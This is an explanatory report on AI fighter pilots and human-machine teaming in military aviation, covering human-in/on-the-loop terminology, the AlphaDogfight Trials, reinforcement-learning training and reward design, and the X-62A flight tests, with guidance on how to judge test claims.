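# AI fighter pilots and human-machine teams in military aviation: what the reports show

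## What an AI fighter pilot is and how to read a report about one

An AI fighter pilot is software that does some or all of the flying and fighting that a human pilot does in a combat aircraft. The core of most such systems is an AI agent, a program that chooses an aircraft's actions from what it observes. Developers usually train the agent in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which the software learns the actions that earn the most reward. Headlines attach the label to four different things:

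- An agent in a simulator flies a computer model of a fighter, against another program or against a person at a second set of controls.
- An agent in a crewed test jet flies a real fighter while a safety pilot sits on board, ready to take control back.
- An uncrewed wingman is a jet without a cockpit that flies with crewed fighters and takes orders from a person. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA.
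- Advisory software leaves the human flying the aircraft and supplies warnings, tactical information or a suggested manoeuvre.

The same software can be used in more than one of these settings. The Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown an agent on its Gripen E fighter. According to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*, the company envisions such agents either helping a pilot in the cockpit or flying an uncrewed aircraft alongside a crewed one. Still, an agent's success in one setting is weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

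Reports sometimes confuse AI pilots with remotely piloted drones and ordinary autopilots. A crew on the ground flies a remotely piloted drone, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, over a data link. Briefing slides for the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (CCA) programme contrast this direct control with commands that express an intent, where a person tells the aircraft what to achieve and the software works out how. An ordinary autopilot holds a course or follows waypoints entered beforehand. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) gives the example of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that first flew in 1998 and could take off, land and navigate by preprogrammed logic. An AI agent instead picks its next manoeuvre in response to what another aircraft is doing. The term "AI" was already used loosely in 2009, when an analyst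 at the Brookings Institution, quoted by Moscioni, called the Reaper "so packed with AI that it can make decisions on its own".

Air forces offer four main reasons for the work. An uncrewed jet can go where commanders would hesitate to send a person, since its loss kills no pilot, and the U.S. Air Force slides list risk-tolerant aircraft among the programme's aims. The service also expects these jets to be affordable, so it could buy more of them, which matters against an opponent with more aircraft. The fourth reason is speed. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an article by a Spanish fighter pilot, argues that human reaction time can use up the seconds that decide a shot, and that software does not black out in a hard turn. That tolerance for hard turns helps much less with a person on board, and the article raises the question of what the software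 should be allowed to do once the pilot has lost consciousness.

### Visual range and the two layers of software

Pilots divide air combat by distance. Within visual range, in a dogfight, they can see each other's aircraft. Moscioni, a US Navy pilot by training, says the outcome there depends on range, angles and closure (how fast the gap shrinks). Beyond visual range, a pilot knows about an opponent only through sensors and data links, and either side may be jamming or deceiving the other.

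It is not yet known how well AI will fight beyond visual range. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre article suggested in 2022 that a human might do even worse against AI there than in a dogfight, because so much of the fight is fast computation. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who managed air-combat AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was more cautious. When it announced an AI-flown F-16, DARPA (2026) quoted him as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI performs and whether people can trust it in the confusion of modern war. His caution looks better founded, since fast computation helps only when the data are right. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described AI-flown mock dogfights as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

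The US Air Force divides an uncrewed fighter's software into two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and carries out manoeuvres. Mission autonomy turns a tactical order into a plan and sends manoeuvre commands to the flight layer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, whose unit develops tactics for these aircraft, calls the mission software "essentially the pilot in the seat". The terms vary between sources. Shield AI (2026), which makes a mission autonomy product named Hivemind, calls the flight layer "platform autonomy".

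A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, specifies how the two layers connect, so that one company's AI pilot can fly another company's jet. On a flight the Air Force disclosed in February 2026, Anduril's CCA prototype, the YFQ-44A, flew under Hivemind and then switched to Anduril's own software in midair. Readers therefore can't tell whose AI was flying from a report that names only the aircraft. The separation also lets a software company update its tactics without changing the code that keeps the aircraft safe. It doesn't protect against bad tactics, which a stable aircraft will still carry out.

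### In the loop and on the loop

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's authority over a particular action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take that action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) links the terms for human control to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human "in the loop", engages only targets that an operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon, with a human "on the loop", lets operators monitor and halt an engagement. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and engages targets without further intervention. Some guided missiles count as semi-autonomous even though they home on a target by themselves, because a person chose the target.

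Readers can get confused when a writer doesn't specify which action the person controls. DARPA describes its AI-flown F-16 tests as human-on-the-loop, meaning that a pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can flip a switch to take over the flying. In those tests, the phrase describes control of the jet's flight, not who would release a missile.

A system's abilities can also differ from the permissions its users give it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that Anduril has marketed with an operator "on the loop". Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the human in the loop. US policy does not settle the matter by default either. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often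 cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that the US directive does not contain.

### One intercept, step by step

The following sortie is invented. A pilot in a crewed fighter leads one uncrewed jet, and her rules for the day do not allow the jet to fire without her approval.

1. Her radar picks up an unknown aircraft far beyond visual range. The pilot decides that it needs a closer look.
2. She marks the aircraft on her display, orders an intercept and sets a line that the uncrewed jet must not cross. The person has now stated an intent and has steered nothing.
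3. Mission autonomy on the uncrewed jet turns the order into a plan, with a route, a height and a side from which to approach.
4. Flight autonomy moves the control surfaces and the throttle to follow the plan, and it keeps the jet within its structural limits.
5. The unknown aircraft turns away. Mission autonomy replans at once and does not ask. The pilot watches and could call the jet back, so she is on the loop for manoeuvring.
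6. The jet's infrared sensor gets a better view, and the mission software suggests that the aircraft is hostile. The pilot checks this against her other information and accepts it.
7. Mission autonomy brings the jet to a firing position and asks for permission. The pilot approves, and the missile leaves. She is in the loop for firing.
8. The missile steers itself to the target that she approved.

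The division of labour follows the one Moscioni quotes from DARPA, in which a human may choose the strategy, target and weapon while the machine handles the details of manoeuvre. If the jet instead fired ten seconds after its request unless the pilot objected, she would be on the loop for firing as well. The software, route and missile would stay the same, and an observer on the ground would see no difference. With a remotely piloted drone, a ground crew would do the planning and steering. With advisory software alone, the pilot would have to fly the intercept in her own aircraft.

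### Six questions for any report

Most announcements in this field describe a real event but leave out some of the conditions. A reader can ask six questions to identify what is missing. Who or what was the opponent? What information did the AI have? Which weapons were real? Where was the human? How many trials did the testers run? Who published the result?

An AI fighter pilot's opponents range from another program to a trained pilot who is trying to win. In April 2026 the X-62A, an F-16 converted by the US Air Force into a test aircraft, flew intercepts under AI control against a T-38, a crewed two-seat jet trainer. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, describes the X-62A as guiding itself into intercept positions. That is a narrower task than beating an opponent who is manoeuvring for a shot.

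The information the software receives can decide the outcome of a fight. In DARPA's 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, an AI won every simulated engagement against a human pilot. The software received the opponent's flight data directly, while the human had to find and judge his opponent by eye in a virtual-reality headset. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre article considers this a significant advantage for the AI, and adds that the contest used a rack of computers too large for a fighter of the time. The X-62A intercepts were a harder test in this respect. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that the agent steered using real-time data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft.

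Readers of a weapons-test report need to check whether the missile and the target were both real. On 30 November 2026 the Air Force announced that the YFQ-42A, General Atomics' CCA prototype, had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. The missile was real, but *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that its target was a digitally simulated aircraft. The shot is good evidence that the jet can release a missile from its internal bay. SlashGear's *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* adds that earlier tests had checked whether the aircraft could communicate with its weapon systems and carry out an operator's commands. Neither the shot nor the earlier tests measured how well the software would choose a target.

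A person may sit in the cockpit, in another aircraft or on the ground. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that an AI-controlled F-16 carried Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, at more than 550 miles an hour while pursuing a crewed jet. When Collins Aerospace's mission software first flew the YFQ-42A in February 2026, a human managed the system from the ground. A person's location alone does not show how much authority they had, so a reader also needs to know which actions the person could veto and which required approval.

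Few announcements say how many trials were run. El Cronista gives Lockheed Martin's count of 27 completed intercepts in eight flights for the X-62A, but readers also need the number of attempts. Even if the agent succeeded every time, a true failure rate of about one in ten would still fit the result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That calculation treats the trials as independent, which repeated runs on the same flight are not. A single missile launch supports almost no estimate of reliability. Early flights may also test very little. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Jensen comparing the CCA software to a student pilot, who must first show that he can stay in his assigned airspace and avoid other aircraft. The aim is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, so any claim that pilots can trust the software depends on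 the numbers of attempts and successes.

The publisher affects what a report includes and how it words its claims. A military release is usually the best source for whether a test took place, its date, the aircraft and the official purpose, but it is also an argument for a programme. In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presented flights on two aircraft types as proof of the approach but gave no count of flights, hours or faults.

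Companies often explain the technology in more detail, but they also have products to sell. The same Air Force release called the work "semi-autonomous flight testing". A month later, Shield AI wrote that its software had demonstrated "full mission autonomy" on the YFQ-44A. Both descriptions can be accurate if "full" refers to what the mission software handled and "semi-autonomous" to the people supervising it, but each gives a different impression of the test. Just Security warns that contractors will often use whatever terms win procurement contracts. Lockheed Martin's count of X-62A intercepts warrants similar caution because the company also makes the infrared sensor that guided the aircraft.

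Independent reporters can question officials and compare a claim with earlier ones. However, much coverage restates a press release, and ten articles based on one announcement count as one source. Headlines can also distort a story. El Cronista's headline on its X-62A article was about replacing pilots, but in the article people still supervise and make the decisions.

A research paper is the easiest kind of report to check because it should state the method, the opponents, the number of trials and the failures. Employees of the company whose software it describes may still have written it. Most trials in these papers take place in simulators, because thousands of simulated fights cost less than a single flight. Simulations therefore tend to produce the strongest statistics in this field, even though they are the least realistic tests.

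## 2016 to 2020: AI pilots beat humans in simulators

In 2015 a program named ALPHA repeatedly shot down a retired US Air Force colonel, Gene Lee, in a simulator, and its developers published the result in 2016. ALPHA fought with missiles beyond visual range, although Discover's *This AI Can Beat a Top Fighter Pilot* described the setting as a dogfight simulator. The company Psibernetix developed ALPHA with the Air Force Research Laboratory to give pilots a capable simulated enemy to train against. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes the method and a sample mission.

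In that mission, four ALPHA jets defend a coastline against two attackers that start 54 nautical miles away. All six aircraft fly equally well, but the attackers carry longer-range missiles and have a radar aircraft watching the whole area. ALPHA has to rely on its own jets' sensors, which are noisy and can fail, and it is not told how many enemy aircraft there are.

ALPHA uses fuzzy logic, in which rules apply by degree instead of at sharp thresholds. An aircraft 30 miles away might count as 70 per cent "far" and 30 per cent "near", so a rule about far aircraft would carry more weight than one about near aircraft. The program has more than 150 inputs. If each had only three labels, a complete set of rules would need at least 3^150 entries, a number with 72 digits. The developers therefore split the problem into a tree of small rule sets, with branches for tactics, firing, evasion, situational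 awareness and the threat to each jet.

ALPHA's developers tuned its rules with an evolutionary method. A training program generated many versions of ALPHA, flew each in the simulator, scored them and produced a new generation. A version lost points whenever its jets were under threat, so a safe win scored higher than a narrow one. In one resulting tactic, a jet on one flank fires a missile mainly to make an attacker turn away, and a jet on the other flank shoots once the attacker's best escape route is gone. The finished program ran on a single core of a desktop processor and could revise its plan for four aircraft every 6.5 milliseconds.

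Lee could easily beat the laboratory's previous controller, but he never scored a kill against the mature version of ALPHA, which shot him down every time. This is good evidence that ALPHA improved on the older software, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against fighter pilots. Lee had graduated from the Air Force's fighter weapons school and had flown in fighter cockpits, but he was an air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from a ground station or a radar aircraft. He also helped to develop ALPHA's tactics and co-wrote the paper. Ernest and Cohen do not say how many fights he flew, and they leave formal results to later publications.

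### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The next well-known contest, DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2019 and 2020, was closer to the popular idea of a dogfight. DARPA ran the trials as a low-risk first step towards Air Combat Evolution (ACE), its programme to fly combat AI on real aircraft. The fullest account is *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). APL built the simulator, wrote the practice opponents and evaluated the entries, so its account is first-hand but not independent.

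DARPA picked eight teams. Seven were companies: Lockheed Martin, Heron Systems, Aurora Flight Sciences, PhysicsAI, SoarTech, Perspecta Labs and EpiSys Science. The eighth came from a university institute, Georgia Tech Research Institute. The smallest entrant had four people. The teams had less than a year to prepare, and met in these events:

| Event | Date | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | November 2019 | APL's agents |
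| Trial 2 | January 2020 | APL's agents |
| Online scrimmage | May 2020 | Each other |
| Final, day 1 | 18 August 2020 | APL's agents |
| Final, day 2 | 19 August 2020 | Each other |
| Final, day 3 | 20 August 2020 | Knockout among the top four, then a human pilot |

DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) dates the first event to October 2019, but DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory hosted it, date it to November.

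Host reports in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* that the teams faced five APL agents in the first round, ranging from "Zombie", which flew straight and level like a cruise missile, to an agent that had taught itself to fight. Col. Dan Javorsek, the former F-16 pilot who managed the trials for DARPA, told Popular Science in *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that the entries in the first event were beginners working out the fundamentals of flight. Many flew into the ground. By January, after about four months, the best agents were making recognisable fighter manoeuvres.

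Every agent flew the same simulated F-16, built on JSBSim, an open-source model of flight physics. The only weapon was a gun, and a very simple one. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the rules. A jet scored hits whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. If *d* is the distance in feet, then inside that cone:

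damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

A jet 500 feet from its target did damage twice as fast as one 1,750 feet away. The weapon fired no bullets, so there was no need to aim ahead of the target, and Fortune (2020) likened it to a laser beam. A jet lost when its health reached zero or its altitude dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither jet had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

On the last day, Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in matches of 20 fights. DeMay and colleagues attributed its success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front.

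Heron's agent fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Coffee or Die, a military magazine, reported that he had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. He wore a virtual-reality headset, and neither side had an advantage at the start of any of the five fights. In the first four, the agent killed him quickly at the merge, the moment when two approaching fighters pass each other. In the fifth, he turned hard away to prolong the fight and survived the early passes, but then lost. According to Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, he never got a shot on target.

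### How an agent learns to dogfight

Reinforcement learning needs a *state*, an *action* and a *reward*. The state is the information the agent receives about the fight at a given moment. For Lockheed Martin's agent, it included the speed, height and attitude of both jets and the angles between them. The action is what the agent does next. Lockheed Martin's agent set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. The reward is a number that scores the result.

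A *policy* connects them. It gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward expected over a fight. Lockheed Martin's team used a method named soft actor-critic, which looks for the policy that maximises the expected sum of

*r* + *α* × *H*

where *r* is the reward at each step, *H* measures how varied the policy's choices are and *α* sets how much that variety is worth. The second term keeps the agent trying new manoeuvres where it has not yet found a good one.

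In the AlphaDogfight simulator, the natural reward was damage to the opponent, which an agent could inflict only by pointing its nose within one degree of the other jet. An untrained agent moves its controls more or less at random, so it almost never does this and gets no reward to learn from.

Developers have two common ways around this. One is *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent. The other is *curriculum learning*, which starts the agent on an easier task and makes it harder as the agent improves. APL preferred a curriculum for its own agents. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards tend to encourage unintended behaviour and limit what an agent can discover, because the developer has already specified part of the solution.

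An agent also needs opponents to train against, and in *self-play* these are copies of itself. APL kept a library of frozen earlier versions. The newest agent fought them until it reached a set win rate, and the software then added a frozen copy of it to the library and started on the next version. The software used Elo ratings, as in chess, to pick stronger opponents more often than weak ones. Older versions stayed in the library because an agent that meets only one style of opponent can end up good at beating only that style.

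Lockheed Martin went further and trained its agent against a league, or mixed pool, of opponents. The agent began with easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of the agent, specialised attackers and defenders, and imitations of rival teams' agents. The pool grew to thirty opponents, not counting self-play. The software arranged more fights against opponents that still gave the agent trouble, but kept a minimum chance of meeting each of the others.

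### Three specialists and a selector

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, finished second in the trials. In its hierarchical design, one policy selects which of three specialist policies, trained by the team, flies the jet.

- The control-zone policy tries to settle behind the opponent, in the region where the opponent can do nothing to shake it off.
- The aggressive shooter goes for close shots that do the most damage, even if they leave it open to a counterattack.
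- The conservative shooter takes any shot that keeps it on the offensive, and works harder to avoid distant fire.

Their rewards account for most of the difference. The control-zone reward depends on two angles, one between the agent's nose and the opponent and one between the opponent's tail and the agent. It is highest when both are small, with the agent behind the opponent and pointing at it. For the two shooters, the team removed the tail angle. A shot from the front was then worth as much as a shot from behind, and both shooters learned to attack head-on.

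The team trained each of the three specialists for up to a month, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. The selector evaluates the fight ten times a second and gives control to one of the specialists. In one example, the agent starts in a better position, closes in, overshoots after about ten seconds, then recovers and scores steady hits at around 22 to 26 seconds.

The selector also gives more weight to later rewards than the specialists do. In both layers, a reward loses 1 per cent of its value for each step of delay. A specialist takes 50 steps a second, so a hit five seconds away is worth only about 8 per cent of an immediate one. The selector takes ten steps a second, so the same hit keeps about 60 per cent of its value.

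The design seems to have helped. The version that the team entered won 62 and lost 26 of 100 test fights against the conservative shooter flying alone, and won 65 and lost 16 against the aggressive shooter. The remaining fights were draws. These results probably overstate its ability a little, because the team chose that version from more than a dozen for doing best against these opponents and one other. Its second place among eight teams is a fairer measure of its ability.

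### How a reward can produce reckless flying

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the reward. If two jets fly straight at each other and close at 1,500 feet per second, they take about 1.7 seconds to go from 3,000 feet apart to 500. Under the contest's damage formula, an agent that keeps its nose on the target throughout does 0.83 units of damage. An opponent that aims half as well does 0.42 units in return. If the agent flew away instead, it would score zero.

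| Reward | Score for the head-on pass | Behaviour that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Damage dealt | +0.83 | Attack head-on at any cost |
| Damage dealt − damage received | +0.42 | Attack head-on whenever its aim is better |
| Damage dealt − 3 × damage received | −0.42 | Avoid the pass |
| Damage dealt − damage received − 2 if the jets pass within 500 feet | −1.58 | Break off early or avoid the pass |

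Under the first reward, a mutual kill scores as high as a clean win. The second doesn't account for collisions, so a pass at 50 feet scores no worse than a pass at 5,000. Because the gun does the most damage up close, an agent trained on the second reward would have every reason to hold its aim until the last moment and risk a collision, even though its developer wanted only accurate shooting.

Similarly, Pope and colleagues list only gun damage and low altitude, not collisions, as ways to lose a jet in the contest. Their shooter policies had no penalty for flying too close to an opponent. Their control-zone policy did, but only to stop it from overshooting when it chased one from behind.

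Training choices can also make an agent too cautious. Lockheed Martin's team gave both jets ten times the normal health while training the shooters, so that fights would last longer and provide more examples of gunfire. In the final, their agent broke off inside about 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept closing in. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7 per cent more hits, but from farther away, and it was often shot down when its opponent had little health left. The team suspects that training with extra health taught the agent to act as if there would be another pass.

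### Testing the headline

Everstine (2020) reported the result the same day in *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The phrase "simulated dogfights" appears in the article's first sentence but not in its headline. Several features of the simulation favoured the software.

The agent's largest advantage was a direct feed of its opponent's flight data, with no sensor error. DeMay and colleagues call this "perfect state information" and list it among the unrealistic features of the trials. The human pilot was at less of a disadvantage than some accounts suggest, because APL designed his display to match what the agent received. It showed the range, the closing speed and an enlarged outline of the enemy jet. An icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, and the screen flashed red when the pilot was taking hits. He still had to read all this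 and turn it into stick movements, and small differences in precision decide the fight when the gun hits whatever the nose points at.

Heron's favourite tactic was also one that pilots are not normally allowed to practise. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that training rules normally forbid pilots to come within 500 feet of each other or to face off directly. Heron's agent sometimes turned away less than 100 feet from a collision. Sandboxx adds that pilots at the event pointed out the violation, and that no such limit applies in a real fight. That is a fair reply, but a pilot who destroys a jet at very close range in a real fight may still fly through the wreckage and lose an engine. The contest's published rules did not penalise an agent for this.

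Banger flew with a headset, so he felt none of the 9 G, or nine times the force of gravity, that the simulated jets pulled. This spared him the strain but also deprived him of the physical cues a pilot gets from a real aircraft.

At 95 per cent confidence, Heron's five wins in five fights also rule out only a true win rate below about 55 per cent. If an agent's true chance of winning each fight is *p*, its chance of winning five in a row is *p*^5, which falls below 5 per cent when *p* is less than 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.55. An agent that wins 60 per cent of its fights would win five in a row about one time in thirteen. To rule out a win rate below 90 per cent, Heron would have needed 29 straight wins.

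The calculation assumes that the fights were independent, but they probably were not. The same agent fought the same pilot each time, and the first four fights ended in much the same way, so they may be closer to one repeated result than to four separate ones. Banger lasted longer when he changed his tactics, and five fights are too few to tell whether he would have found a way to counter the agent. The calculation also applies only to him, so it can't support a claim about fighter pilots in general.

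The 5–0 score leaves out some evidence in the agent's favour, including that the losing pilot never landed a shot. Heron's agent also had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, by the Center for Public Integrity's count. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent, which had just lost heavily to Heron's, also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0. The best agents were therefore very likely better than this sort of opponent at this simulated task. But Pope and colleagues' claim that their agent "outperformed human expert pilots" is too broad, because it rests on a match against one pilot.

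### What the organisers claimed

DARPA's stated aim was more modest than the headline. Before the last day, the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round* (2020) said the trials would test whether effective dogfighting agents were feasible. Afterwards Javorsek said the goal had been to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that an agent could quickly learn basic manoeuvres and use them in a simulated fight. He said the AI had beaten a human "in this limited environment". He told Fortune that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone".

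The trials met that aim. Most teams produced agents that could attack, defend and fight from a neutral start, and the winner was a company from outside the usual defence contractors. DeMay and colleagues add that DARPA wanted software to work alongside pilots, not replace them.

Some officials were less careful. David Honey, then DARPA's acting deputy director, opened the final by declaring the tools ready for weapons system designers to use. Javorsek himself asked how today's fighter pilots differed from horse-mounted cavalry. The trials could not support Honey's claim, because no agent had yet dealt with a faulty sensor or a real aircraft.

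Lockheed Martin's engineers had already found that identical copies of their agent gave slightly different outputs on two types of graphics processor. The outputs differed only in the sixth decimal place, but the agent made fifty decisions a second, so the differences compounded into different flight paths and turned some wins into losses. The team fixed the problem by cutting the numbers to fewer decimal places. The next steps they listed were training with partial and estimated information, simulating other types of aircraft and narrowing the gap between simulation and flight. DARPA also planned to move from simulation to flight in ACE, first with small drones and then with full-size F-16s.

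## 2021 to 2024: AI flies a real fighter against a human pilot

DARPA skipped the small drones and moved ACE's agents straight from the simulator to a full-size F-16 in December 2022. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more. DARPA could skip the drones because the Air Force already had a jet for testing unproven flight controls.

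That jet is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The school also calls it VISTA, for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft, and has used it since 1992 to show student test pilots how other aircraft handle. When a pilot moves the stick, VISTA's simulation computers calculate how the imitated aircraft would respond and move the F-16's controls to produce that response. VISTA can imitate a drone such as the MQ-20 or, as in the AI flights, a standard F-16.

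The Air Force designated the jet the X-62A in June 2021 as part of an upgrade. According to Hatch and Kozaitis in *Air Force Aircraft Incorporates Machine Learning To Test Cutting-Edge Capabilities*, it finished the upgrade in 2022. ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air* (2023) lists the new parts. Calspan, which supports the jet, supplied a newer simulation system. Lockheed Martin supplied the algorithm that imitates other aircraft and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, which lets a program give the commands instead of a pilot.

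An agent on board sends its commands as if it were still flying a simulated jet. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the X-62A, called this arrangement a "sandbox for autonomy" in a DARPA video quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. If the jet exceeds software limits called safety trips, the simulation system disengages and leaves the safety pilot with a normal F-16. An older briefing, the USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, gives limits of +6.8 and −2.44 G with the system engaged, well below the 9 G that agents pulled in the AlphaDogfight simulator. The upgrade may have changed those limits.

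The separation meant the learned agent could fly the X-62A without being certified, because the safety trips and the safety pilot could each cut it off and neither depended on the agent working. Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School at the time, said in the same video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for "flight critical systems". Engineers can inspect ordinary flight software rule by rule, but a neural network's behaviour is spread over many numerical weights.

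### The first flights

AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports that ACE shared the flights with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme. The laboratory's agents fought beyond visual range, and ACE's agents dogfought. All of their opponents were simulated, so a bad decision could not cause a collision with an opponent.

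ACE's agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL, the laboratory that had built the simulator for the AlphaDogfight trials. Shield AI had bought the winner of those trials, Heron Systems, in 2021. APL also wrote the models of the simulated weapons and the software that connected each company's agent to the jet. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, and on some days pilots completed tests for both programmes within hours of each other.

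The Lockheed Martin release carried by ASDNews refers to a "17-plus hour flight by an AI agent". Seventeen hours is almost certainly the total for the series, an average of just under an hour and a half per flight.

### The dogfights of September 2023

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot, though the weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the tests as the first in which AI flew an F-16 against a crewed F-16 within visual range.

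The team increased the danger in steps. The X-62A first defended itself, then attacked, and finally flew high-aspect engagements, in which the jets start nose to nose. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour".

The figure of 1,200 miles an hour is probably the two jets' closing speed, with each flying at about 600. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* instead reports that the X-62A flew at Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound, which is close to an F-16's top speed and far too fast for a turning fight. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, the jets would cover 2,000 feet in a little over one second. That distance is four times the 500-foot minimum in normal training rules, which Heron's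 agent had ignored in the simulator.

Kohler says the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and a speaker in DARPA's video says the agents broke no training rules. This is good evidence that the agents flew acceptably in the set-ups the team chose. It would be stronger if Kohler had also given a count of automatic safety trips, which can disengage an agent without any action by the pilot.

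The number of dogfights is also unclear. Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024) dates all 21 to between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the 21 flights came before the dogfights. Either way, the number of test flights does not give the number of fights against a human, and one flight can include several fights.

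Many articles also get the date wrong, because the fights took place in September 2023 but the Air Force and DARPA did not announce them until April 2024. SlashGear's *A Human Pilot Battled An AI-Controlled F-16 In A Real Dogfight* gives the April date first and the September date further down.

### The gap between simulation and flight

Hefron told reporters that before these tests the agents had practised in "billions" of simulations, where they consistently beat human pilots. After the December flights, he said the team had found "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but no major problems. DARPA has not said how large the differences were. Such differences can come from the aircraft, the information that reaches the agent or the rules it has to follow.

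A simulated F-16 only approximates a real one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one model of the X-62A. The model's developers measured how the jet responded at a number of flight conditions, fitted a simple linear model with a time delay to each, and stitched the models together. The simulator has to estimate the jet's response between those conditions, which can introduce errors. A hard-turning fight passes through many conditions in a few seconds, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning may have learned to rely on a response that the real jet doesn't give.

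Delay also matters, because a sensor or data link always reports where the opponent was a moment ago. An opponent crossing in front of the agent at 800 feet per second, 2,000 feet away, moves 80 feet in a tenth of a second. An agent that points at a position that old is off by about 2.3 degrees. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, an error of more than one degree was a miss. An agent can learn to allow for a delay only if its developers put a realistic one into the simulator.

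The ACE flights tested this part of the gap only lightly. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face "non-cooperative adversaries". The crewed F-16 therefore most likely reported its own position to the agent. If so, the software would have kept much of the advantage it had in 2020, when it received its opponent's flight data directly. Later X-62A tests began to fill this gap. They included intercepts with a live infrared sensor, covered in Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, and missile evasion, reported by The Aviationist (2026).

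The biggest change to how an agent could fight came from the rules. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent could win with a turn that would have damaged a real F-16. The team added structural limits before the flights. APL also put the training rules into the software, including those that keep aircraft apart, so an agent that had learned to win by flying straight at its opponent had to find another tactic.

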